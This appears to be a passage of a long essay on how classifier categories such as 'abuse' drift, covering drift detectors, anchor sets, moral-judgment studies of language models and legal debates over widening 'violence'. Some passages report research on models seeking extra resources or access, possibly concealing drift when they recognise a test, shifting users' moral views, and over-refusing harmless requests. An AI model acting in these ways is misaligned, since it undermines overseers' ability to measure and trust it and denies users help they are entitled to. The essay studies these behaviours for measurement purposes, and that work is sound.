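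These traits are styles and beliefs rather than category boundaries, so the experiment is only an indirect test. Results have differed for other measures. Roe and colleagues cite a study in which political bias grew over training cycles in GPT-2, an older, smaller model. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured the gap between how well a model recognised women's and men's occupations from their biographies. The gap generally grew over rounds of training on synthetic text, but stayed roughly level when the text was written by people. Whether self-training causes drift therefore depends on whether something in the process shifts the model in the same direction each round.

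### Mistakes that leave no evidence

Fresh human labels can correct a boundary only if they cover the cases the system gets wrong. Suppose the score at which a forum removes messages has risen from 0.60 to 0.80. Insults that score between those points stay visible, and readers can report them. If the boundary has fallen to 0.40 instead, the forum removes harmless messages that score between 0.40 and 0.60, and readers can't point out the mistake because they never see the messages.

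If the forum takes its human labels only from messages that readers can see, r is effectively zero between 0.40 and 0.60. User reports would then correct a narrowing of the category but not a widening. Appeals provide some evidence, but only from writers who appeal. Chatbot refusals have the same problem, since a user who can't get an answer to a harmless question may simply leave, and nothing in the record would suggest that the refusal was a mistake. This argument is based on how the data are produced, and the size of the effect is unknown. A forum could reduce the effect by asking people to label a random sample of removed messages.

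Developers including Google and DeepMind have also used Perspective to filter the text on which language models train. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that did this. Perspective flagged too much African-American English, LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs, so the filter removed a disproportionate amount of this text. As a result, models may have become worse at understanding and producing such text.

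Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels to train models, then used Perspective to grade those models. DExperts, a method for steering language models away from toxic text, used it for both. Suppose Perspective wrongly gives a friendly greeting a high toxicity score. A model that has learned to avoid the greeting then gets a better grade than one that uses it. Human judges could have caught the error, which another Perspective score would not reveal. Hartmann and colleagues argue this from published studies and did not measure how much the errors grew.

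### When models change the people who label

Both the toy model and the remedy of fresh labels assume that human judgment stays independent of the AI models. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change its users' moral views. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, under which some acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other from utilitarian principles, under which an act's rightness depends on its overall effect on well-being.

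In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. In half the dilemmas, causing harm would produce a greater benefit. In the other half it would not, so both principles rejected it. The standard method for separating the two inclinations uses

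U = (share of harm rejected when the benefit is small) − (share rejected when it is large)

D = (share rejected when the benefit is large) / (1 − U),

where U is the utilitarian inclination and D the deontological one. Someone who rejects harm in nine of the ten small-benefit dilemmas and six of the ten large-benefit ones has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86. The researchers report the results on a rescaled measure:

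| Chatbot and inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological chatbot, deontological inclination | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian chatbot, utilitarian inclination | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The immediate shifts were about one standard deviation, which is large, and most of each shift remained two weeks later. But participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions rather than adopted a general principle.

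A second study, of 274 Americans, included a control group that used no chatbot and asked about 11 new policies, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. A stronger deontological inclination after using the deontological chatbot was linked to less willingness to vote for each policy. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect. These estimates depend on a statistical model of how moral inclinations affect policy views, so they are weaker evidence than the shifts in moral inclinations.

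Neither study asked participants to label abuse. For such shifts to reach a classifier, raters would have to use these chatbots, and their judgments would have to shift on insults and threats, not just on dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others. Many raters would also have to shift in the same direction, or their changes would cancel out, and a developer would have to train the next model on their labels.

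If all this happened, fresh human labels would no longer hold the boundary in place. Suppose that in each round the raters' boundary moves towards the model's by a share c of the gap between them. The gap then settles at d / (r + c). With d = 0.01, r = 0.05 and c = 0.01, it is about 0.17, so the model agrees with its raters slightly better than when they don't change, where the gap is 0.20. But both boundaries keep moving away from where the raters began, by about 0.0017 every round, without limit.

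## How to tell what has moved

When opinion changed on "Okay, grandpa", the forum's flag rate stayed the same. As long as the same messages kept arriving at the same rates, every other statistic that the forum could compute from unlabelled messages and their scores would also stay the same, because only the labels changed.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. One experiment changed the recorded outcomes of loans but not the applications. Four monitors, which tracked the applications, the model's scores and two measures of its certainty, showed exactly zero change in every period. This result was guaranteed because none of those measurements depended on the recorded outcomes, so it is a check on the software rather than independent evidence.

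Opinions and messages often change together, and *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that detectors that don't use labels rely on this. If people who come to dislike jibes about age also stop writing them, a monitor could detect the drop in messages, but it would detect the same drop if the jibes had gone out of fashion.

### What standard drift detectors measure

A drift detector is a program that monitors a stream of data and raises an alarm when something changes. Some detectors compare recent messages or scores with older ones. A common measure for this, the population stability index (PSI), sorts scores into bins and computes

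PSI = the sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Many companies treat a PSI above 0.2 as drift. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes counting the cases about which the classifier is uncertain instead, and reports fewer false alarms than from monitoring the inputs. Other detectors track the classifier's error rate, which requires labels. The forum that receives only ten different messages shows how these measures differ, with one bin for each message and scores from 0.45 to 0.75 counted as uncertain:

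| | Flag rate | PSI | Uncertain messages | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 50% | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| Exam week | 60% | 0.14 | 30% | 20% |
| Feud | 60% | 0.06 | 16% | 8% |
| Opinion changes on "Okay, grandpa" | 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |

The PSI stays below 0.2 throughout, even in exam week, when every additional flag is a mistake. A statistical test on enough messages would detect the shifts during both exam week and the feud, but also changes that don't matter. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant and none of the changes mattered in practice.

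Only the error rate registers the change of opinion. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced one of the best-known detectors of this kind. After each message, the forum tells the detector whether the classifier was right. If p is the share of mistakes among the first i messages, its standard deviation is

s = √[p × (1 − p) / i].

The detector stores the values of p and the standard deviation s from the moment when p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and declares drift when it reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s. The system then trains a new model using only the messages since the warning.

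Suppose the classifier makes 100 mistakes in its first 1,000 messages, so p is 0.10 and s is about 0.0095. The warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.128. If opinion on "Okay, grandpa" then changes and the classifier misjudges 20% of new messages, it takes on average about 110 more messages to reach the warning level and 240 to reach the drift level.

Exam week would trigger the same alarm just as quickly, because it also doubles the error rate. The detector therefore can't distinguish a change in the raters' views from a run of jokes that the classifier has always misjudged. It also needs every message to be labeled almost immediately, which rarely happens on a forum.

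Alarms also depend on which periods a detector compares. A slow change may be invisible from week to week but obvious from year to year. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, add that people can rarely verify whether real drift occurred. Better accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove that it did, since training on recent data often helps anyway. On 11 data streams, they found that ordinary methods without a detector often did better than those with one.

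### Old and new models, old and new labels

To separate the causes, a forum needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases that it judges again at intervals. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses one to monitor a language model that grades other systems' answers. The anchors and their human labels never change, so a change in the anchors' scores must come from the grader. Because the labels are fixed, this method can't detect a change in the human standard, so the forum also needs new human labels.

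Suppose a forum has 1,000 anchor messages. A year ago its raters called 400 of them abusive. The old model also flagged 400, with 50 false alarms and 50 misses. The forum now runs the new model on the same messages and asks raters to label them again without seeing the old labels.

If the model has widened its category, suppose it flags 80 more messages, of which 20 were abusive by the old labels. If the raters have widened theirs, suppose they call 80 more messages abusive, of which the old model already flagged 20. If both have widened, suppose 50 messages are new to both categories. The table gives false alarms first and misses second:

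| What has moved | Old model, old labels | New model, old labels | Old model, new labels | New model, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Only the model | 50, 50 | 110, 30 | 50, 50 | 110, 30 |
| Only the raters | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 30, 110 | 30, 110 |
| Both | 50, 50 | 110, 30 | 30, 110 | 40, 40 |

Testing the new model against the old labels shows whether the model's category has changed. The model will produce more false alarms and fewer misses if its category has widened, and the reverse if it has narrowed. Testing the old model against the new labels shows whether the raters have changed how they apply the category.

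If both have moved, a forum that tested only its current model against current labels would count 80 mistakes instead of 100, and might conclude that the classifier had improved and nothing else had changed. The same would be true if the raters had gradually adopted the standard of a chatbot they use. Good agreement between a model and its raters therefore doesn't show that either has stayed the same.

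The total can also stay the same while individual decisions change. A model that starts flagging 80 messages and stops flagging 80 others still flags 400, so the forum should count changes in each direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends responding according to how the scores change when a new model replaces an old one as a judge. If all the scores have shifted together, the operator can adjust them. If the cases now rank in a different order, the operator has to score the old cases again with the new model. If the new model can no longer tell the cases apart, the operator should not use its scores. Resetting a threshold, as Shire and Kim did after model updates, corrects only a shift of the whole scale.

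The forum has to save the old model's scores before an update, because the provider may withdraw that model. It should also test the model between announced updates. *Who Drifted* does this by inserting one anchor into the ordinary stream of messages at regular intervals. An unannounced change to the model moves the scores of both anchors and new messages, while a change in what people write moves only the scores of new messages.

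### Adding fresh messages

An anchor set contains no new slang and no messages about this month's events, so the forum also needs random samples of real traffic. Suppose it kept 1,000 messages from last year and collects 1,000 more this month:

| | Last year's messages flagged | This month's messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 70 |
| New model | 65 | 90 |

The forum's flag rate has risen from 5% to 9%, or from 50 to 90 flags per 1,000 messages. The old model flags 20 more messages per 1,000 this month than last year, so half of the rise seems to come from the messages and half from the model. But the new model flags 15 more of last year's messages than the old one did, which would attribute 15 of the 40 extra flags to the model and 25 to the messages. The two splits differ because the new model adds 20 flags on this month's messages but only 15 on last year's. Reporting all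 four flag counts, one for each model on each set of messages, avoids an arbitrary choice between the splits.

These numbers don't show whether the new messages are more abusive, but the forum could find out by mixing both samples and having the same raters label them. If the raters find more abuse in this month's sample, abuse has become more common. If they find the same amount, this month's messages contain more harmless material that resembles abuse, like the joke in exam week.

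### Finding the boundary

Counting changed verdicts shows that a boundary has moved but not how far. To measure the distance, the forum can write series of messages that range from mild to severe. Levari and colleagues used a graded series like this, made of coloured dots.

Suppose people have agreed on a severity from 0 to 1 for each message. The share of messages that a model flags at severity s often follows an S-shaped curve,

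share flagged = 1 / [1 + e^(−k × (s − m))],

where m is the midpoint, the severity at which the model flags half the messages, and k is the steepness. Vertical expansion lowers the midpoint. A lower k means that the model has become less consistent. The forum needs many series for this, because a classifier that always gives a message the same score will either flag it every time or never.

| Severity | Before (m = 0.6, k = 15) | Wider (m = 0.5, k = 15) | Less consistent (m = 0.6, k = 5) |
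|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 18% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 50% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 95% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 99% | 73% |

The less consistent model flags fewer severe insults than before. A forum that tested only mild insults would miss this drop and might wrongly conclude that the model had widened the most.

Detecting horizontal expansion requires a separate series for each kind of case. If the old model did not flag even severe insults about age, its curve for age has no midpoint on the scale. If the new model flags the severe ones, the category has expanded to include them. An average over all kinds could hide this change, because a rise in the flag rate from 0% to 50% for one of ten kinds raises the average by only five points.

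Boundary pairs test whether a model separates similar cases correctly. López-Ávila and colleagues' extra training data reduced both wrong and correct refusals on such pairs, which could simply mean that the model had become less willing to refuse. A measure from signal detection theory can distinguish this from better discrimination:

d′ = z(correct refusal rate) − z(wrong refusal rate),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Moving a threshold leaves d′ unchanged if the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves with the same spread. Here d′ rises from about 1.8 to 2.9, so the model refused less and also became better at separating the two halves of each pair.

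### Verdicts that change without drift

A language model may give different verdicts on the same message, so its verdicts on some anchor messages will change even if the model has not. Running an unchanged model on the anchors twice gives a noise floor, the amount of change to expect by chance.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this noise and then tested how much a change of wording adds to it. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong in a personal conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the fault lay with the writer, the other party, everyone or no one, or said they could not tell. Another model then rewrote the posts without changing the underlying conflict.

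| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three repeats did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Persuasive additions, such as other people's support | 10.8% |
| New narrative viewpoint | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 55.0% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva place the small edits within the noise. But a single new verdict should differ from the majority of three earlier ones less often than three repeats fail to agree, probably in about 3% to 6% of cases. The small edits may therefore have had a slight effect. The figure for no instructions is uncertain for another reason. A model had to infer those verdicts from free-form advice, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66% of a sample.

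Rewriting the posts in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, which is well above the noise, but the change in viewpoint may not be the main cause. The original posts were already in the first person, and rewriting them as a more neutral first-person account still changed 21.3% of verdicts. Most of the effect may therefore come from removing the forum's vocabulary and style.

Borderline cases were the least stable. When a model had first blamed no one, 54.0% of its verdicts changed after rewriting, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other party. The forum should therefore measure the noise floor on its own anchors, especially those near the boundary, and keep their wording and the instructions the same. Writing each anchor in several ways and averaging the verdicts would also make the result less dependent on any one phrasing.

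Some changes in wording should affect a moral judgment. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added morally relevant context to dilemmas, for example by making the person in danger a family member instead of a stranger. They averaged over three question formats, two answer orders and ten repeats. For most of the 22 models, the added context raised the probability of choosing to break a moral rule by 5 to 15 percentage points.

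A small survey of 132 people found shifts of similar size, but family ties had the largest effect on people, while consequences had the largest effect on most models. This sensitivity isn't necessarily an error, but if someone added context to an anchor between two tests, the change in verdict would look like drift.

A provider can also change a model's settings without changing the model. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 scenarios with reasoning switched on and off. Switching it on changed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. With the settings unchanged, verdicts varied between repeats on up to seven scenarios, so even the larger figures may partly reflect noise.

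### Calibrating the test

A laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice and by weighing objects of known mass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies this idea to detecting changes in a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down.

For self-interest, one of the dispositions tested, Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would take more resources or access than its task required. Each question had six phrasings, and another model classified the answers. As a null test, every version of every model answered all the questions twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points in either direction, and the average difference was 0.6 points. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 versions, the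 number expected by chance.

Kaplan then created drift of known strength by training models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, of which a chosen share gave subtly harmful advice. The table shows how much less often Qwen3.5-9B declined the extra resources or access than a version trained only on correct advice, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
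|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers would have passed a test with reasoning on, although its behaviour without reasoning had changed greatly. Its hidden states had also moved most of the way towards those of the model trained only on harmful answers. A provider that turned reasoning off to save money could expose this change without further training. Averaging can also hide a change. In an earlier run, the overall score across seven dispositions fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

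When a test finds no drift, Kaplan reports how much could still have gone undetected. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the comparison model. That figure is more informative than "no significant change", which could also describe a test too small to detect drift.

The classifier that scored the answers contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise on self-interest, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than improving the classifier. Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel out if the same judge scores both versions. For example, a judge that never detects sarcasm will miss it in both tests but can still measure other changes. It would miss a change that affected only sarcasm, and its biases would not cancel if its provider updated it between the tests.

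Kaplan's experiments measured the behavior of two small models rather than how they classified cases, so the results are not evidence that a category of harm moved. But the method would also work for categories. A forum could lower its classifier's threshold by known amounts and check whether its anchor set detects each change.

### How many cases a five-point change requires

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so

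questions needed = questions used × (smallest detectable change / desired change)².

With 30 questions, the smallest detectable change in self-interest was about 6.5 to 10.8 points for the less predictable models, so detecting a five-point change would take about 50 to 140 questions, each in six phrasings. Kaplan's test of harmful requests used 35 single questions and could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. By the same formula, it would need roughly 170 to 760 questions to detect a five-point change.

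For an anchor set with yes-or-no verdicts, the number of anchors needed is about

(2.8 / 0.05)² × (c − 0.05²),

where c is the share of anchors whose verdict differs between the two versions. If 10% differ, a five-point change in the flag rate requires about 310 anchors. If 25% differ, it requires about 780. Without anchors, a forum would need about 1,570 different messages in each period if it flagged around half of them, because the samples themselves would also vary.

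The 1,000 anchors in the earlier example are therefore enough. If an unchanged model gave different verdicts on 80 of them, about 40 would change in each direction. In the example, all 80 changed from harmless to abusive, which is very unlikely to be noise.

### How anchor sets go wrong

An anchor set becomes misleading if its cases enter a model's training data, because the model may learn the old labels for those cases while its boundary moves for others. Public tests are especially exposed. Lu and colleagues, for example, used XSTest's safe prompts for both training and testing. A private set is safer, but a forum reveals it to the provider each time it sends the anchors to a hosted model. To check for leakage, the forum could take a sample of anchors and write a new, matching message for each. If the model agrees with the human labels much more often on the original anchors than on the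 new messages, it has probably learned the original labels.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Judges in Kaplan's study rated its questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, but this does not rule out that another model could deliberately conceal its drift. Anchors drawn from real messages would be harder to recognise as tests.

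An anchor set from ten years ago contains no recent insults, and some of its messages may have acquired new meanings. If raters now call "What a gammon" abusive, the meaning of "gammon" may have changed while their standard stayed the same. Asking raters what each message means would help distinguish a change in meaning from a change in standard.

School testing has a similar problem. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has to reflect current teaching but also stay comparable with earlier years. AIR's *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) recommends small, continuing revisions. A forum could likewise replace a tenth of its anchors each year, and link the results by having the same model and raters judge both the outgoing and incoming anchors.

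The choice of anchors can create an apparent change. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that selecting exam answers by their first scores can distort both the agreement rate and the usual test for a change in scoring. A forum that chose its anchors from messages the old model flagged would exaggerate any narrowing, as probably happened in the comparison of Perspective's old and new scores. Random selection avoids this problem, and weighting the results can partly correct it.

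Changes in raters' judgments also need to be compared with how much raters normally disagree. NAEP's scoring system mixes in answers from earlier years to check whether scorers have changed. According to NCES, the government agency that runs the assessment, agreement should approach 100% on a simple maths question, but 60% is acceptable for a complex writing task. Agreement across years should be about the same as agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. If two raters agreed on 80% of a forum's anchors last year, 80% agreement between last year's raters and this year's is no sign of drift.

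Even trained scorers can change their standards over time. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that scorers became slightly stricter on short English answers, while on essays they became stricter about some qualities and more lenient about others. The overall effect on pupils' results was very small. Scorers of school essays have detailed guides and training, so the standards of people who rate abusive messages may well shift more.

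The forum should also show its raters the same mix of cases each time. If last year's raters saw the anchors mixed with ordinary messages and this year's see only the anchors, abuse will seem much more common to this year's raters. They may then narrow what they count as abuse, as people in Levari and colleagues' experiment narrowed what they counted as blue when blue dots became more common.

Labels from a single group measure only that group's standard, and a change in the mix of raters can look like a change of opinion. Recruiting the same proportions of older and younger raters each time would remove one source of this error. Keeping each rater's answer and age group would show whether one age group or all of them had changed their standard.

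## When a changed boundary is moral learning and when it is error

An anchor set can show that a boundary has moved, but not whether it should have. People argued about such changes, including to the meaning of "violence", long before there were classifiers. British judges had to decide whether "violence" in a housing law covered psychological abuse, and a peace researcher in Oslo proposed that violence can occur even when nobody attacks anyone.

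### A court widens "violence"

Under the Housing Act 1996, an English council had to treat people as homeless if staying at home would probably expose them to domestic violence, even if the area was short of housing. In August 2008 a woman named Yemshaw left her husband, taking her two young children, and asked Hounslow council in London for help. She said that he shouted in front of the children and that she was scared he might hit her if she confronted him. The council decided she was not homeless because he had never hit her or threatened to. It relied on a 2006 ruling that violence involves physical contact.

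In *Yemshaw v London Borough of Hounslow* (2011), five UK Supreme Court judges unanimously allowed Ms Yemshaw's appeal and sent the case back to the council. They held that domestic violence includes intimidating behaviour and other abuse that may lead to harm, as well as physical violence. Lady Hale, who wrote the leading judgment, argued that "violence" has several meanings, which can change over time, and that courts may use an updated meaning if it fits the law's purpose. She took the purpose here to be ensuring that nobody has to stay in a home where they are at risk of harm. Lord Rodger saw no reason why Parliament would have wanted to protect people from physical harm but not from psychological harm.

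Lord Brown seriously doubted that Parliament had meant anything beyond physical violence, but he did not feel strongly enough to dissent. Dave (2011) notes in a housing law blog post, *The brilliant Baroness*, that Lord Brown saw more urgency in cases of physical violence. That difference matters because the rule gave these applicants a right to housing however scarce it was.

The wider category still had limits. Lady Hale told housing officers to judge, as objective outsiders, whether future abuse was likely. They also had to distinguish an ordinary marriage breakdown from a relationship in which one spouse keeps the other in fear. The Daily Mail nevertheless ran the headline "Shout at your spouse and risk losing your home". UKSC Blog's *Coverage of Yemshaw judgment raises questions of responsible legal reporting* (2011) found several inaccuracies in the article.

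### Violence without an attacker

Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, defined violence as whatever keeps people's physical and mental condition below what it could be. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably not violence, because nobody could have prevented it, but the same death today is, because medicine can prevent it. Galtung called violence "personal" when someone commits it, as when a husband beats his wife, and "structural" when it results from how a society is organised, as when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance.

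Galtung wanted peace to mean the absence of violence. If only deliberate attacks counted as violence, a society could be at peace while its people starved needlessly. He also insisted that a wider concept should follow from a principle rather than be a list of undesirable things.

Coady's *Violence* (1998) objects that such definitions include too much and build condemnation into the word. He would rather argue openly about whether violence is sometimes permissible than settle the question by definition. Cawston's *What is Violence?* (2015) quotes Coady's later objection that preventing attacks and correcting unfair wages may require quite different methods. Using one word for both encourages people to look for one solution. A forum would have this problem if its classifier put a defence of low wages in the same category as a death threat.

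Cawston is more critical of narrow definitions. Following the philosopher John Harris, she considers rebels who poison a water supply or lock people in their homes to starve. Neither act is forceful, so a group could renounce violence in the narrow sense and go on killing. This is a good argument against defining violence by force. But the rebels still attack people, so the example does not show that violence can occur without an attacker.

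*Structural Violence*, a reply to Coady, argues that a careful reading of Galtung answers each of Coady's criticisms. But Galtung wrote that he would sometimes say "social injustice" instead of "structural violence", to avoid overworking the word "violence". That seems to support Coady, because it suggests that a separate term could serve much of the same purpose.

### Loyalty to the authorised standard

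Ekins (2012), in *Yemshaw and "updating" statutes*, argues that the judges amended the law, which only Parliament may do. He points out that the statute covered threats only if the abuser was likely to carry them out, and that it is awkward to speak of carrying out a threat of psychological abuse. He also objects more generally that words change their meaning for reasons unrelated to whether a law ought to change. If the law changes with them, no responsible body has considered the change, and the changed law applies to people who acted before it changed.

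The objection also applies to content moderation. Suppose a forum's policy bans abuse, and a retrained model begins to flag "Okay, grandpa" because people now use the word "abuse" more broadly. The forum's rules have changed in practice, although its managers never discussed the change and flagged users had no warning.

However, applying a rule only to the cases its authors had in mind is also a choice, and one that may defeat the rule's purpose. British courts presume that a statute is "always speaking", so judges should take account of changes since Parliament passed it, as Head of Legal's *Is a digital newspaper a newspaper?* (2023) explains. In the case discussed there, the Supreme Court still declined to count digital editions as newspapers for tax purposes, so the presumption does not always widen a category.

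Someone who agrees with Ekins could apply an old law to new facts but refuse to give its words new meanings. Nobody who wrote an old law about newspapers could have considered digital editions, but psychological abuse already existed when Parliament first wrote the housing rule in 1977. By 2011 people took it more seriously, a change that is called concept shift in machine learning.

How closely a classifier follows a standard doesn't show whether the standard is good. Meta had the power to narrow its hate speech policy in 2025, and a classifier could follow the new policy exactly whether or not the change was right.

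### One concept, better understood

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people can change how they apply a standard and still be following the same standard. Suppose a father tells his children to treat people fairly. He has some examples in mind, but if the children later convince him that one of his own habits is unfair, he can accept that his instruction covered it all along. Dworkin distinguished the concept of fairness, which the father and children share, from a conception, which is one account of what fairness requires. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster, Brey and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same distinction with the philosopher John Rawls's "justice as fairness", which is one conception of justice. On this view, the judges in Yemshaw kept the concept of violence and adopted a better conception of it.

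Concepts also need some development because no definition anticipates every case, a feature that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may not settle whether roller skates are banned. A decision about roller skates fills a gap in the rule without contradicting it. Hopster and colleagues add that some vagueness can be useful because it lets people adapt a concept to its context.

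The weakness of this approach is that almost anyone can claim to have found a better conception, as Galtung's supporters could with structural violence. One check is whether the new conception explains the clear cases as well as the disputed ones. Lord Rodger's argument does fairly well here. If domestic violence is serious because one person deliberately harms another, then psychological abuse belongs in the category. Ekins replies that a concern with harm would also extend to living with someone who uses drugs or has criminal associates. But neither has to involve deliberate mistreatment, so Lord Rodger's reason for widening the category does not, on its own, extend to them.

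The same check works for "Okay, grandpa". If the forum bans insults that demean people for things they can't change, that rule covers age, even if the raters overlooked it. A model that flags the message because "grandpa" often appears near insults isn't applying that rule, and it may also flag a post about somebody's grandfather.

### What the category is for

The philosopher Sally Haslanger asks what people need a concept for. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, cite her argument that "woman" and "man" should stand for different concepts than they do now, which would help in the fight for gender equality. On this approach, a change in a category is an improvement if it makes the category serve its purpose better, even if the new meaning departs from ordinary usage.

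*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses this method to defend a broad concept of AI safety, which covers bias, loss of privacy and economic harm as well as catastrophes. It argues partly on practical grounds that if a narrow concept leads policymakers to ignore research that would reduce those harms, that is a reason to revise the concept. Fearnley and Habli described a similar widening of "safety" as concept creep. But they analysed usage, while *What Is AI Safety?* is about what the concept should accomplish, so agreeing on how usage has changed would not settle the disagreement.

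People want different things from a category, and those with the most power may choose its purpose. Galtung wanted an ideal of peace that would rule out grave injustice, and Coady wanted to separate problems that have different remedies. This disagreement is easier to handle when a category has a definite consequence. The meaning of "violence" in the Housing Act determined who could get a home, and the meaning of "abuse" on a forum may determine which messages are deleted. The same word can reasonably have a wider boundary in a survey of how people treat each other than in a system that deletes messages automatically.

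A category's purpose gives little guidance on where its boundary should be if that purpose is vague. According to *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), a harmless model should refuse requests that could create risks or opportunities for harm, even if the user intends none. Taken literally, this would include requests for advice on sharpening a kitchen knife. A chatbot's category of harm also has to leave room for useful answers, and a definition that mentions only harm doesn't specify how much.

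### A new word for an unrecognised wrong

Sometimes people can recognise a wrong without stretching an old category. The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's unwanted sexual advances. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she could say only that she had left for personal reasons, and the authorities turned her down. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist, and women like Wood lacked a shared way to explain what had happened to them, partly because women had had little influence over the common vocabulary. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice.

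Hopster and Löhr give a less political example from medicine. By the 1960s, mechanical ventilators could keep patients with no significant brain activity breathing indefinitely. Doctors and families did not know whether to regard such patients as dead or alive, or whether surgeons could use their organs. The new concept of brain death, with its own ethical rules, addressed these questions. Hopster and Löhr call this adaptation. The concept of death needed an addition to remain useful, but it did not need to improve.

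Parliament eventually did something similar with housing law. The *Domestic Abuse Act 2021* replaced the phrase "domestic violence or other violence" in the homelessness rule with "violence or domestic abuse". It defined the two terms separately and included psychological abuse in domestic abuse. People in Yemshaw's position kept their protection, which now came from the legislature, as Ekins would want.

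People may take a new word less seriously than an old one. A council officer might think that someone suffered only abuse and not real violence. The Act addresses this by giving people who suffer either one the same right. A forum could likewise create a separate category for demeaning remarks instead of widening "abuse", and decide how to treat each category. But the new category won't change what the classifier does unless someone adds a policy and labelled examples for it.

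### How the change came about

Another approach is to examine the process that produced the new boundary, rather than whether the boundary is better. Suppose two raters begin to label "Okay, grandpa" as abusive. One has read complaints from older users, discussed them with colleagues who disagreed, and remained free to change her mind. The other gets a bonus for every flag. They now draw the same boundary, but only the first rater's change looks like learning.

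*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes changes in values that people would endorse after reflection from changes that result from pressure or manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots may disempower their users, turns this distinction into working criteria. A user who changes their mind after thinking over a chatbot's view counts as having genuinely learned if they feel that the new position represents their own values. So does someone who revises a moral view after correcting a factual mistake.

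Successful manipulation can also leave people feeling that their new values are their own. Besides asking how people feel afterwards, investigators could ask whether they knew that someone was trying to influence them, whether they heard opposing arguments and whether they could have stopped. Many cases would still fall in between. If a rater's standard shifts because clear abuse has become rare, nobody has manipulated him, but he has not chosen the change either.

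A fair process can also lead to a bad result. A forum might consult its users carefully and then vote to permit insults against an unpopular minority. The way a boundary changed is therefore better evidence of whether people were entitled to change it than of whether the new boundary is right.

### Dilution and excessive punishment

Haslam warned that a wider concept of harm might trivialise its most severe forms. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described how people judge conduct by what is normal around them, and so may condemn mild acts more harshly when serious wrongdoing is rare. If the penalty was designed for serious cases, applying it to a wider category will punish some people too much.

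On an ordinary day on the forum, 40 messages in 100 are abusive, and ten of those are the threat "I will find you and hurt you." Counting the ten copies of "Okay, grandpa" as abusive raises the total to 50. The threats then make up 20% of the category instead of 25%, so the label "abusive" gives a moderator slightly less information about danger. If the forum suspends the sender of every abusive message for a week, one suspension in five is for a remark about age.

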